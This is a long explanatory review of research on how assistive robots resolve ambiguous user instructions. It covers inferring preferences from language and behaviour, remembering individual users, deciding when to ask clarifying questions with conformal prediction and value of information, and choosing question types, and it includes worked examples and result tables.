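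The pragmatic learners made fewer communication errors as training went on, while the literal learners' error rate stayed the same. The pragmatic learner did nearly as well with teachers who favoured colour or texture as with a teacher who avoided ambiguous instructions altogether. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report these results only as graphs, without numerical values. The test was also very small, and the learner could adapt only because the teacher pointed out every mismatch, which a human teacher would also have to do.

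### Does she mean this time or always?

"Stay away from the laptop" could be a request for this trip only or a lasting preference. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, using flight bookings instead of a robot. When a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", that flight may also be expensive. A system that learns only from the chosen flight may conclude that she likes paying more, just as the robot in the two-path example may conclude that the user wants the mug near the person. But the customer's words suggest that the airline mattered to her.

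Their speaker model combines two reasons for choosing words:

P(words | preference, scene) = α · P_action(words | preference, scene) + (1 − α) · P_reward(words | preference)

P_action describes a speaker who only wants the listener to pick the right flight from the available options. P_reward describes a speaker who wants to convey her general preferences, regardless of the options. The experiments used α = 0.5, which weights the two equally.

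To collect data, Lin and colleagues paired online workers for a booking game. One player received random weights on eight flight features, such as price and number of stops, and described the flight she wanted to the other, who tried to book it. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers then used the weights each model inferred to choose the best of three flights in new sets, and measured how often the choice was right. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

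| What the model learns from | Correct choices in new sets |
|---|---|
| The chosen flight only | 52.8% |
| The description only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| The description, without a speaker model | 52.7% or 53.6%, depending on the method |

Modelling the speaker thus added four to five percentage points when the system learned from the description alone. Lin and colleagues report a benefit of five to six points, but they compare against the model that also uses the chosen flight. Descriptions helped most at the start of a game, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first. Chosen flights became more useful later, because each one gives information about all eight features, including any the speaker never mentioned.

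The test favoured the method somewhat, because it used the 91 games in which the players had understood each other best. The combined model also couldn't distinguish statements of preference from statements that only identify a flight. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may be either. A model that correctly chose in each round whether to rely on the flight or the description would have reached 62.9%.

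An earlier study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), also found that pragmatic inference helped, and its pragmatic model came close to human performance when it learned from live users. However, good results on recorded data may not carry over to individual users. A neural network beat the literal model on the full set of recorded utterances but only tied with it when both learned from individual people.

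### Fitting a request to a plan

A person who asks for help is usually already doing a task, and their actions so far can help show what they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses those actions to interpret requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Its system, CLIPS, starts from a list of possible goals and works out how the person and the robot could reach each one together. It then uses the noisily rational model to calculate how probable the person's movements so far would be under each plan. A language model estimates how probable the request would be as a short description of the plan's next steps. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities to score each goal.

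The main test had 30 grid puzzles, with four gems behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. The person took some steps and made one request, and the assistant had to infer which gem she wanted. The table shows the average probability assigned to the right gem. An assistant that treated all four gems as equally likely would score 0.25.

| Method | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
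| CLIPS, with movements and words | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, with words only | 0.55 |
| CLIPS, with movements only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |
| Human raters | 0.67 |

The person's movements were not very informative alone but helped a lot when combined with her words. GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images, did hardly better than chance, but it dates from 2023 and saw only the last frame of each animation, so its score is weak evidence about current models. In a simulated household with more possible goals, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone. In one of these problems, a person sets out three plates and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that she needs three of each.

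CLIPS can also act sensibly while the goal is still uncertain, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the door that led to two of the gems she might want. The robot with two readings of "Stay away" used the same reasoning to choose a path that suited both.

If a robot that learns from shared activity treats its own behaviour as evidence of the plan, then standing still while it waits for instructions will suggest a plan in which nobody needs its help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore update the probabilities only on what the person does and says.

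CLIPS has to check every goal on its list, which becomes impractical as the list grows. The researchers wrote the puzzles so that context would matter, so their results don't show how often context is enough to clarify an ordinary request. CLIPS also inferred only which object or task the person had in mind, but not how they wanted the robot to carry it out.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, trained a neural network to make similar inferences without going through a list of goals. In their example, a person who has been putting books into a box says "Could you pass that from the sofa?", and the robot should hand her a book. The network predicts the specific task she has in mind, then plans its actions from that prediction instead of from her original sentence. An optional earlier stage predicts which part of her overall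 plan she wants help with.

The network completed 64.5% of tasks on average in HandMeThat, a text-based household simulation. It did better than both GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step and networks that went straight from the sentence to actions. Inferring the intention first also helped GPT-4. But Wan and colleagues trained their network on examples labelled with what the person really wanted. A simulation can provide such labels, but a robot in a home would have to get them from its user.

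### What would most people want?

When neither the user's wording nor her behaviour settles what she meant, the robot can use a prior, its initial assumptions about what people are likely to want. Most people don't want coffee spilled on a laptop, and a robot that knows this can often guess what "Stay away" refers to. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues all started with every preference or goal equally probable, so their results don't show how much a more informative prior would help. Lin and colleagues suggest a prior in which travellers tend to like cheap flights, but it would not have helped in their own study because the players' preferences were random.

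A language model can supply common sense without anyone writing down a prior. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) provides a rough measure of how often this is enough to identify what a user wants. In the paper's example, iced tea, water and coffee would all satisfy the request "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". The tests give a language model a vague task and several acceptable actions, only one of which suits a particular user. Without any information about the user, four recent language models chose the right action 50.3% of the time on average in kitchen tasks, 28.0% in tidying and 30.8% in fetching objects.

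The researchers made up the users' preferences, and real people's preferences may be more typical. But the fetching tasks depended on tastes such as preferring Coke to Pepsi, which are hard to predict from common sense, so a robot needs to know about the individual user.

### Remembering one user

Abugurain and Park (2024) give the example "Go to the room I like the most" in *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models*. The meaning is clear, but even a robot with perfect knowledge of the scene could not work out which room it is, because only the user knows. Their robot asks once, keeps the answer in a record of the conversation, and uses it the next time. They did not measure how reliably it retrieved the right answer. Three systems from 2026 store more than past conversations, and each keeps a different kind of record.

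Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR system stores rules in plain English, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It asks the user up to ten questions in advance, summarizes the answers as a short numbered list, and gives the list to a language model whenever the model has to choose an action. The researchers compared CLIPR with methods that store other kinds of information.

| What the language model has | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
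|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| Transcript of an interview (GATE) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Rules summarized from examples of her choices (TidyBot) | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Rules summarized from an interview (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

CLIPR was more accurate than GATE in all three settings, which suggests that summarizing an interview as rules is more useful than keeping the transcript. However, another language model played the users, with instructions to stick to a fixed profile, and real users may be less consistent.

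In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time in familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In unfamiliar situations the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Every method did better in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the unfamiliar ones were probably not the harder test the researchers intended. It is also unclear whether participants taught the system their own preferences, because the scenarios had preset correct answers and the paper mentions a fixed preference profile.

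*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) presents a system of the same name that learns by watching the user, without asking her questions. A robot records what she does, where she does it, what she says, and what she asks the robot to do. A language model that accepts images rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, strength and memory. The robot then fits a simple statistical model that separates the tasks she did herself from those she asked for help with. If she often asks for things from high shelves but never for things on the floor, the model learns that she prefers help with reaching up.

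For a vague request, the language model proposes up to ten tasks and rates the relevance of each to the scene and to the user's recent activities. The robot multiplies each relevance rating by the task's preference score from the statistical model. For example, measuring out detergent, with a relevance of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.3, gets 0.27. Picking up a dropped sock, with a relevance of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.9, ranks higher at 0.54. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, with relevance in place of the speaker model and the user's habits as the prior. However, nobody has checked whether the scores behave like probabilities.

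Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with three sets of videos that all ended with the same request, "help me with the laundry". When the user had asked for help with reaching high in the earlier videos, the robot most often suggested taking a garment from the top of the dryer. When she had asked for help with bending down, it most often suggested picking up a sock, and when she had asked for help with lifting heavy things, it most often suggested fetching the detergent. At least one of its top two suggestions both matched her habits and helped to start the washing machine in nine of ten trials for reaching, and in all ten trials each for bending and lifting.

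Without the preference score, both suggestions missed her habits in seven of ten reaching trials and six of ten lifting trials. The paper does not report a similar drop for bending, perhaps because the sock on the floor was easy to notice anyway. The trials repeated the same videos, so they show how consistent the system is rather than how well it works for different people. Nobody has tested it with users who could say whether the robot guessed what they wanted. Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average. Using less computation cut this to a little over 20 seconds but made the results somewhat worse.

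Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, designed a system for people with paralysis, who may find it exhausting to compare dozens of robot behaviours. The user watches the robot and reacts in her own words. A reaction such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" doesn't specify when the robot should slow down, so a language model interprets it using her medical background, the stage of the task, and a standard framework from occupational therapy. The model writes a default setting with exceptions and a reason for each, for example a medium distance by default but a larger one when the robot approaches her side.

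Software then converts these statements into three decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that set the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it notifies her. The robot can follow the trees in later tasks without asking her or using a language model.

Ten adults with paralysis watched recordings of a robot fetching items for a meal. Giving spoken or typed reactions took them about six minutes on average, and a questionnaire about the same settings took four. In a third method, they repeatedly picked the better of two settings, and completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit. Participants found reacting in their own words much less tiring than the comparisons. The difference between reacting and answering the questionnaire was small, and neither method did better on every measure.

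Three occupational therapists judged the resulting settings safe and consistent with what participants had said, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them. But both groups were judging descriptions of the robot's behaviour, because the robot never ran with the personalized settings. Shankar and colleagues also did not test whether the questionnaire would have produced better settings. The study is therefore better evidence that people find this way of teaching easy than that the robot learns the right preferences.

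### Unusual users and changed minds

Guessing from context and past behaviour can fail people who differ from the typical user or whose preferences have changed. Suppose 90% of people who say "Stay away" in a certain scene mean away from the laptop. A robot that always assumes this will be consistently wrong for the other 10%, so a user who means "Stay away from me" will have hot coffee carried past her every time.

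The usual reply is that a guess need not be final. PARAssist suggests a task and waits for the user to accept it, and it can give a reason, such as having seen the user in the laundry room. The robot can also revise its guess after a mistake. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the user means the laptop rather than herself, and treats each correction as three times as likely if she means herself. Two corrections make the odds even, and a third changes the guess. Correcting the robot three times is tolerable if it remembers the corrections, but having to start again the next day is infuriating.

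But the same arithmetic makes a robot with a long memory slow to adapt when someone changes her mind. If it starts with even odds and then sees ten choices that favour the laptop, ten choices the other way only bring it back to even. PARAssist limits this by learning only from the past seven days, so if a user hurts her shoulder, her new choices don't have to outweigh months of reaching for things herself. The short window also makes the robot forget preferences that rarely come up. Aliasghari and Nejat did not test what happens when a user's habits change.

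CLIPR provides the best evidence that a robot can recover from wrong beliefs about a user. Hyk and Saisubramanian started it with rules opposite to the user's real preferences, and with feedback on its choices, it became more accurate than a language model with no rules. It also resists bad advice by accepting a new rule only if the rule does at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has judged since the last change. This check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers.

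This safeguard could delay a correct update when a user really changes her mind. Suppose she has judged 20 drinks since the last rule change, always preferring them cold, and then starts to want them hot. A new rule to serve drinks hot would be wrong about all 20 earlier decisions, so CLIPR would reject it until she had judged another 20. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that they assume stable preferences and designed the check to correct mistakes in the interview, not to follow changes in preference.

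The occupational therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted the robot to guess more. They criticized the system for not adjusting its settings to a user's diagnosis before she had given any feedback, and for not reducing notifications as she got used to the robot. A default based on the diagnosis might spare a new user an unpleasant first encounter, but it would be wrong for someone whose needs differ from others with the same condition. The study has no results for either adjustment because the system waits for explicit feedback and doesn't update its settings during use.

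Asking for confirmation does not remove the risk entirely. When a user accepts one of PARAssist's suggestions, the robot stores the task as another example of something she wants help with. If she accepted only because the suggestion was good enough and she was in a hurry, the robot will still be more likely to suggest similar tasks, and her habits will seem to confirm its guess.

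## When should a robot stop and ask?

A robot told to "Stay away" can always ask "From what?" One short answer could replace most of the guesswork from context and habits, but if the robot asks before every trip, it may save the user little effort over carrying the mug herself. The robot can therefore err by acting on a wrong reading or by asking when the meaning was already clear.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures two errors, overstepping and overasking. The overstep rate is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong, and the overask rate is the share of clear instructions that lead to a question. Neither rate means much without the other, because a robot can bring either one to zero by always asking or never asking. The paper also counts a third error, asking the wrong question. If the user wants a soda, the robot may be right to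 ask which one, but it shouldn't include an apple among the options.

### Why the model's own confidence isn't enough

The simplest rule is for the robot to ask whenever a language model's confidence in its best interpretation falls below, say, 80%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, which QuickLAP also had to assume. If the model's confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time, the robot will act on many wrong interpretations without asking.

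Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, found that a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, can miss ambiguity in some instructions and treat clear ones as ambiguous. In one example, a robot can insert a block into a left or a right hole, and the user says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". If every movement the robot is considering ends in the right hole, the model strongly favours that hole and overlooks that the user may be left-handed. When the researchers had the model reason step by step first, it often treated clear instructions as ambiguous, and in some tests the robot would have asked about nearly every instruction.

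Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that models with adjustable reasoning time generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

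Some ambiguities are also harder to detect than others. In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a planner that looks up objects and their positions in a structured description of the scene. They tested it on a simulated tabletop, with 100 trials for each kind of ambiguity and 100 clear trials. With the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the planner detected 99% of vague instructions, such as "place something over the green bowl", and 96% of cases where the object was missing, but only 77% of cases where two objects matched. Rana and colleagues explain that with two red blocks on the table, the model can pick up either one and appear to have followed the instruction. "Stay away" poses the same problem when the laptop and the person are on opposite sides, since a detour away from either one appears to follow the instruction.

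The planner may have detected so much ambiguity partly because it asked too readily. If its overall detection score of 80% is averaged over all 400 trials, it handled only about half of the clear scenes correctly.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a way to decide when to ask that does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated. Their system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

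1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias in comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend on their length.
2. Before the robot goes into use, researchers collect N calibration scenes and label the correct option in each. A scene's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.
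3. The researchers choose a target success rate, written 1 − ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q̂.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose the model gave the correct options in nine calibration scenes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Each scene's score is one minus that probability. For a target of 80%, the cutoff is the score ranked 10 × 0.8 = 8th from the lowest. That score is 0.75, so the probability threshold is 0.25.

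Suppose a user says "Stay away", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to the laptop, 0.35 to the person and 0.15 to the table. The laptop and the person are above the threshold, so the robot asks which of them she means. If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the robot would have avoided the laptop without asking.

The method works because the new scene comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenes. If we rank all ten by score, the new one is equally likely to be in any position, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. If it is, its correct option clears the threshold.

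This argument holds no matter how bad the model is. An overconfident model often gives the correct option a low probability in the calibration scenes, which lowers the threshold and leaves more options in each new scene. A robot with a poor model therefore asks its user more questions, but it still meets its target.

KnowNo used 400 calibration scenes. For tasks with several steps, it scored each example by the lowest probability the correct option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

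### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the correct option will be among those the robot keeps in at least, say, 85% of scenes. This guarantees 85% task completion only if the user answers every question correctly and the robot can carry out whatever she chooses. In the remaining scenes, the robot may act on a wrong reading without asking.

The 85% target is also an average over all scenes. If half of the instructions are clear and half are ambiguous, a robot that succeeds on 100% of the clear ones and 70% of the ambiguous ones meets the target. A user who often speaks vaguely will get worse results than the target suggests.

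The calibration scenes might also be unusually easy by chance, which would set the threshold too high. With 400 scenes and a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a true rate of roughly 81% or less. With 80 scenes, that rate drops to about 75% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a slightly stricter target, so that the original target is met for 99% of calibration sets.

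The hardest condition to meet is that scenes in use must resemble those in calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate a robot with their own instructions, which nearly always name the object. The model assigns high probabilities to the correct options, and the resulting threshold is 0.70. At home, a user says "Stay away", and the model assigns 0.75 to staying away from the laptop and 0.25 to staying away from her. The robot keeps only the laptop option and doesn't ask, even if such guesses are wrong half the time with this user. The calculation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot never learns which option was correct unless somebody tells it.

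### Better reasoning, fewer questions

Conformal prediction can make a robot ask often enough, but it can't help the language model tell plausible options from irrelevant ones. Liang and colleagues tried to improve this ability with introspective planning, which gives the model examples of good reasoning before it judges a new scene.

To prepare the examples, people mark the valid options for 400 tasks, and a language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For each new instruction, software retrieves the three examples with the most similar instructions. The model reasons about the new scene in the same way before giving a probability for each option. Conformal prediction follows as before, with another 400 tasks for calibration.

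If the reasoning raises the probabilities of correct options during calibration, the threshold rises too, and fewer irrelevant options pass it. Liang and colleagues report that their method asked fewer needless questions than KnowNo while keeping the same statistical guarantee.

The explanations can also settle questions that a user shouldn't have to answer. If there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, "Place the bowl in the microwave" means the plastic one to anyone who remembers that metal doesn't belong in a microwave. If one bowl is plastic and the other is ceramic, the robot still needs to ask.

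### What is an answer worth?

Conformal prediction counts the readings that remain possible but does not account for the stakes. Suppose "Stay away" means the laptop with a probability of 0.6 and the person with a probability of 0.4. A right guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If the robot acts on the likelier reading, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it scores 1. The answer is therefore worth 0.8, and the robot should ask if the burden on the user, measured on the same scale, is less than that.

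This difference between the expected reward with and without the answer is the question's value of information. It depends on the available paths as well as the probabilities. If one path stays far from both the laptop and the person and has a reward of 0.9 under either reading, the answer can raise the reward only from 0.9 to 1. The value of information is then 0.1, although the robot is just as unsure what the user meant.

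Many systems instead measure uncertainty as entropy and ask questions until it falls below a threshold. Entropy is 0 bits when one reading is certain and 1 bit when two readings are equally likely. The table compares the two scenes above with a third, in which the robot is 95% sure but a wrong guess could scald someone and gives a reward of −10.

| Scene | Entropy | Best result without asking | Result with the answer | Value of the question |
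|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each detour suits one reading | 0.97 bits | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One path suits both readings | 0.97 bits | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 95% sure, but a mistake is dangerous | 0.29 bits | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

An entropy threshold can't distinguish the first two scenes. If it is low enough to make the robot ask in the third, the robot also asks in the second, where the answer hardly matters. The conformal threshold of 0.25 from the earlier example has the same weakness, and it makes the robot ask in the first two scenes but not in the dangerous third scene.

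Users sometimes give wrong answers, which makes questions less valuable. In the first scene, if one answer in ten is wrong, the robot can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after asking, so the question is worth 0.6.

A robot may also do better to act first if the user can easily correct it. Suppose answering a question and correcting the robot each lower her utility by 0.1, and a false start does no harm. Asking first always lowers it by 0.1, but acting first does so only in the 40% of cases where the guess is wrong, or by 0.04 on average. The robot should then act and wait to see whether she objects. If the false start could spill coffee on her, a correction might come too late, and asking first is safer.

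### Testing the value-of-information rule

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this rule to requests in ordinary language with a system called REVOIR. In their tests on ambiguous questions, a language model lists five possible meanings of the request and rates how well each fits the conversation. It proposes five clarifying questions, simulates the user's answer to each question under each meaning, and estimates how good the resulting response would be. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it. It can also simulate a correction after the response, to judge whether acting first would be better.

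Their direct comparison with an entropy threshold used a simulated user and no robots. The user asked the system an ambiguous factual question, such as who played Santa in a film that exists in several versions, and another language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the conversation ended with the system's answer. The two REVOIR rows differ in how many words the user was willing to read and write before messages incurred a penalty.

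| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions, since the methods' answers differ little in quality. The gap widened when users could correct the system after it answered. With the smallest budget, REVOIR then needed 2.2 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 11.9 for the entropy threshold. REVOIR was the only method whose total fell when corrections were allowed.

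These simulated users were probably harder to please than real ones. In a sample of the conversations, they rejected 18 answers, but human annotators found 10 of those satisfactory. A real user might need fewer corrections, which would make asking first even less worthwhile.

The second test is closer to robotics, although it has no physical robot. In ADAPT, a text-based household simulation, an assistant prepares meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when it had seen example profiles of other users, and 49.5% when it had not. An earlier system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

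Without the example profiles, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. This suggests that most questions in the simulation were unnecessary. But it doesn't show that weighing rewards works better than measuring uncertainty, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not try an entropy threshold in this test. They also set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A real user may value her time more highly, and the researchers name tests with real users as an important next step.

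### Does asking help a real robot?

*Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz et al., 2025) tested clarifying questions on a real robot arm. Its model, AmbResVLM, takes a camera image and an instruction, lists the objects the task involves, and determines whether the instruction is ambiguous. If it is, the model asks a question and uses the answer to mark the right object in the image. A separate program, trained on five demonstrations of each task, then moves the arm.

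The arm had to put a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray. Chisari and colleagues ran each task 20 times in each of four conditions. The average success rate was 97.1% with AmbResVLM, compared with 69.6% for the best version without it, which found objects by matching the image to the demonstrations.

| Condition | Image matching | AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Only one object fits | 96.7% | 98.3% |
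| Other objects of the same colour | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Several cups, bowls or loaves, user wants the one from the demonstrations | 76.7% | 95.0% |
| Several cups, bowls or loaves, user wants a different one | 10.0% | 96.7% |

Nearly four fifths of the improvement comes from the last condition. Image matching usually failed there because it tended to choose the object from the demonstrations, and the user had no way to tell the robot that she wanted the yellow cup instead of the blue one. The experiment shows how much a robot benefits from being able to find out which object the user wants. It gives little evidence about whether AmbResVLM asks at the right times, and Chisari and colleagues don't report how often it asked in these trials.

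A separate test on images suggests that AmbResVLM asks far too often. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. In real-world scenes, AmbResVLM recognized 78% of these, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. Assuming an exactly even split, it also flagged about 84% of the clear instructions. In simpler simulated scenes, it recognized 97% of the ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged about 90% of the clear ones.

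Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.59 in real scenes and 0.68 in simulated ones. A robot that asked about every instruction would have scored 0.67. The version of KnowNo that Chisari and colleagues used for comparison had similar scores of 0.60 and 0.64, even though it received a correct list of the objects in each scene. Chisari and colleagues note that a tendency to ask prevents failures but demands more effort from the user than necessary.

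### Unclear instruction or missing skill?

A robot may also hesitate because it can't do what the user wants. If it has learned to put blocks only in the right-hand hole, asking "Left or right?" won't help a user who wants the left one. Yuan and colleagues designed a system, UPS, that tells this problem apart from an ambiguous instruction.

UPS starts from a robot that has learned movements from demonstrations. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a neural network predicts what the camera would see after each. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". These descriptions and "none of the above" become the options in a multiple-choice question. UPS uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep.

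| Options kept | Likely situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | The instruction is clear and the robot has the skill | Carries out the movement |
| Two or more options | The instruction is unclear | Asks the user what she wants |
| Only "none of the above" | The robot lacks the skill | Asks a person to take over the controls, and learns from the correction |

Two changes make this work better than KnowNo's version would. KnowNo aims to keep at least one acceptable option, but UPS aims to keep all of them, so that it doesn't settle on one acceptable option when the user might prefer another. UPS also has the model list the possible intentions behind an instruction and estimate how likely each one is. The probability of an option is then

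P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

where the sum runs over all the intentions. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a right-handed user and 0.3 to a left-handed one, and all ten movements end in the right hole. The left-handed reading fits none of them, so "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the user says that she is left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for help with the movement.

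Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system with 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They then tested it in 40 more trials, in which a real robot arm had to put a cup in either the bin for clean items or the bin for dirty ones. The table shows the 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, such as "just put the cup away".

| System | Succeeded | Failed | Asked for help with the movement |
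|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Model chooses the movement, without calibration | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| UPS with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| UPS with questions, after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The calibrated questions mainly prevented wrong actions, which fell from eight trials to two. In five other trials, the robot correctly recognized that none of its movements would work. In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios. This corresponds to the rise from 50% to 80%, half of which comes from asking and half from learning new movements. After learning them, the robot no longer asked for help, but it failed in four trials instead of two. With only 20 trials per system, all of these differences are uncertain.

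Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of a trial's steps in which a person had to intervene, counting each clarifying question as one step. On the cup task, the share was 6% with UPS, 10% when a person watched the robot and stepped in as needed, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several trained versions of it disagreed about how to move. UPS reduced effort because the robot asked for hands-on help only when none of its movements would work.

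The cup test also closely matched calibration, because its instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions. In the simulated task, where the test instructions were new, success after learning was 70% for clear instructions and 65% for ambiguous ones, both below the 85% target. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and the descriptions of them are correct.

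### When the robot will remember the answer

Most of these tests ended when the robot had chosen the right object or completed the right plan. None checked whether the robot learned a reward it could use on later tasks. The household simulation comes closest because it scores preferences, but each score covers only a single meal.

A wrong reading does more harm if the robot learns from it. In the first scene of the earlier example, the answer was worth 0.8 for one trip. If the robot stores its reading of "Stay away" as a lasting preference and uses it on 50 similar trips, the answer is worth 40. The user would probably correct the robot long before then, but even if she did so after five trips, the answer would be worth 4. A question that is too much trouble for a single trip can be worth asking about a lasting preference.

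A learned mistake can also go unnoticed while the laptop and the person are side by side, and do harm only once they are on opposite sides. By then, the user may have forgotten the remark that caused the mistake, making it harder to correct.

An error rate that seems acceptable for a single task also compounds when the robot stores its interpretations of instructions. If a user gives ten lasting instructions and the robot has an 85% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 20% chance of getting all ten right, assuming the errors are independent. With a target of 99% for each instruction, that chance rises to about 90%. But a stricter target lowers the threshold for asking, so the robot will ask more questions.

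A stricter target would not be enough to adapt conformal prediction to lasting preferences. Someone has to label the correct option in every calibration scene. An observer can often tell which bowl a user meant, but not how much she cares about the distance between a mug and a laptop. Preference weights can also take any value, so the robot would first have to reduce them to a short list of options.

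A robot learning a lasting preference doesn't always have to ask at once. If one path is worth 0.9 under both readings, the robot can take it now and ask when the user has her hands free. Over 50 such trips, the answer is worth 5 in total, and waiting until after the first trip loses only 0.1. Until she answers, the robot should store both readings with their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, because if it keeps only the likelier one, it will no longer have a reason to ask.

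## What should a robot ask so that the answer settles the matter?

If a user says "Stay away," the robot can ask "From what?" Her two-word answer, "The laptop," identifies the object she meant, but not how long a detour she would accept to avoid it. The robot could also ask her to demonstrate a path, choose between two paths, or describe how a path should change.

| Question | The answer reveals | The answer leaves open | Cost to the user |
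|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal: "Stay away from what?" | Which object she means | How much it matters | A few words |
| Demonstration: "Show me how to pass the laptop" | How she balances everything she attends to | What she attended to | Guiding the arm by hand for about 15 seconds |
| Choice: "This path or that one?" | Which path she prefers overall | Why she prefers it | Watching two paths and pressing a button |
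| Comparison in words: "How should this path change?" | Which feature should change, and in which direction | How far it should change | Watching a path and saying a sentence |

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al.) compared the effort of demonstrating a path with that of choosing between paths, using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that rates workload from 0 to 100. Twelve people guided a real arm by hand, and twelve others chose between simulated paths. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for demonstrating and 3.8 for choosing. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrating and 17.4 for choosing, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the scores were 22.7 and 20.1. Choosing takes less physical effort, but it may take about as much thought.

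### Neglected or unimportant?

When a feature such as the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next, the user may have neglected it or may not care about it. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which Merker and colleagues presented at Robotics: Science and Systems 2026, detects such features and asks about them.

The noisily rational model has a single β for how reliably a person chooses what she prefers. ASQ gives each feature its own β, which measures how much attention she paid to it:

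P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Attention and preference weight appear only as a product, so different users can produce the same demonstrations.

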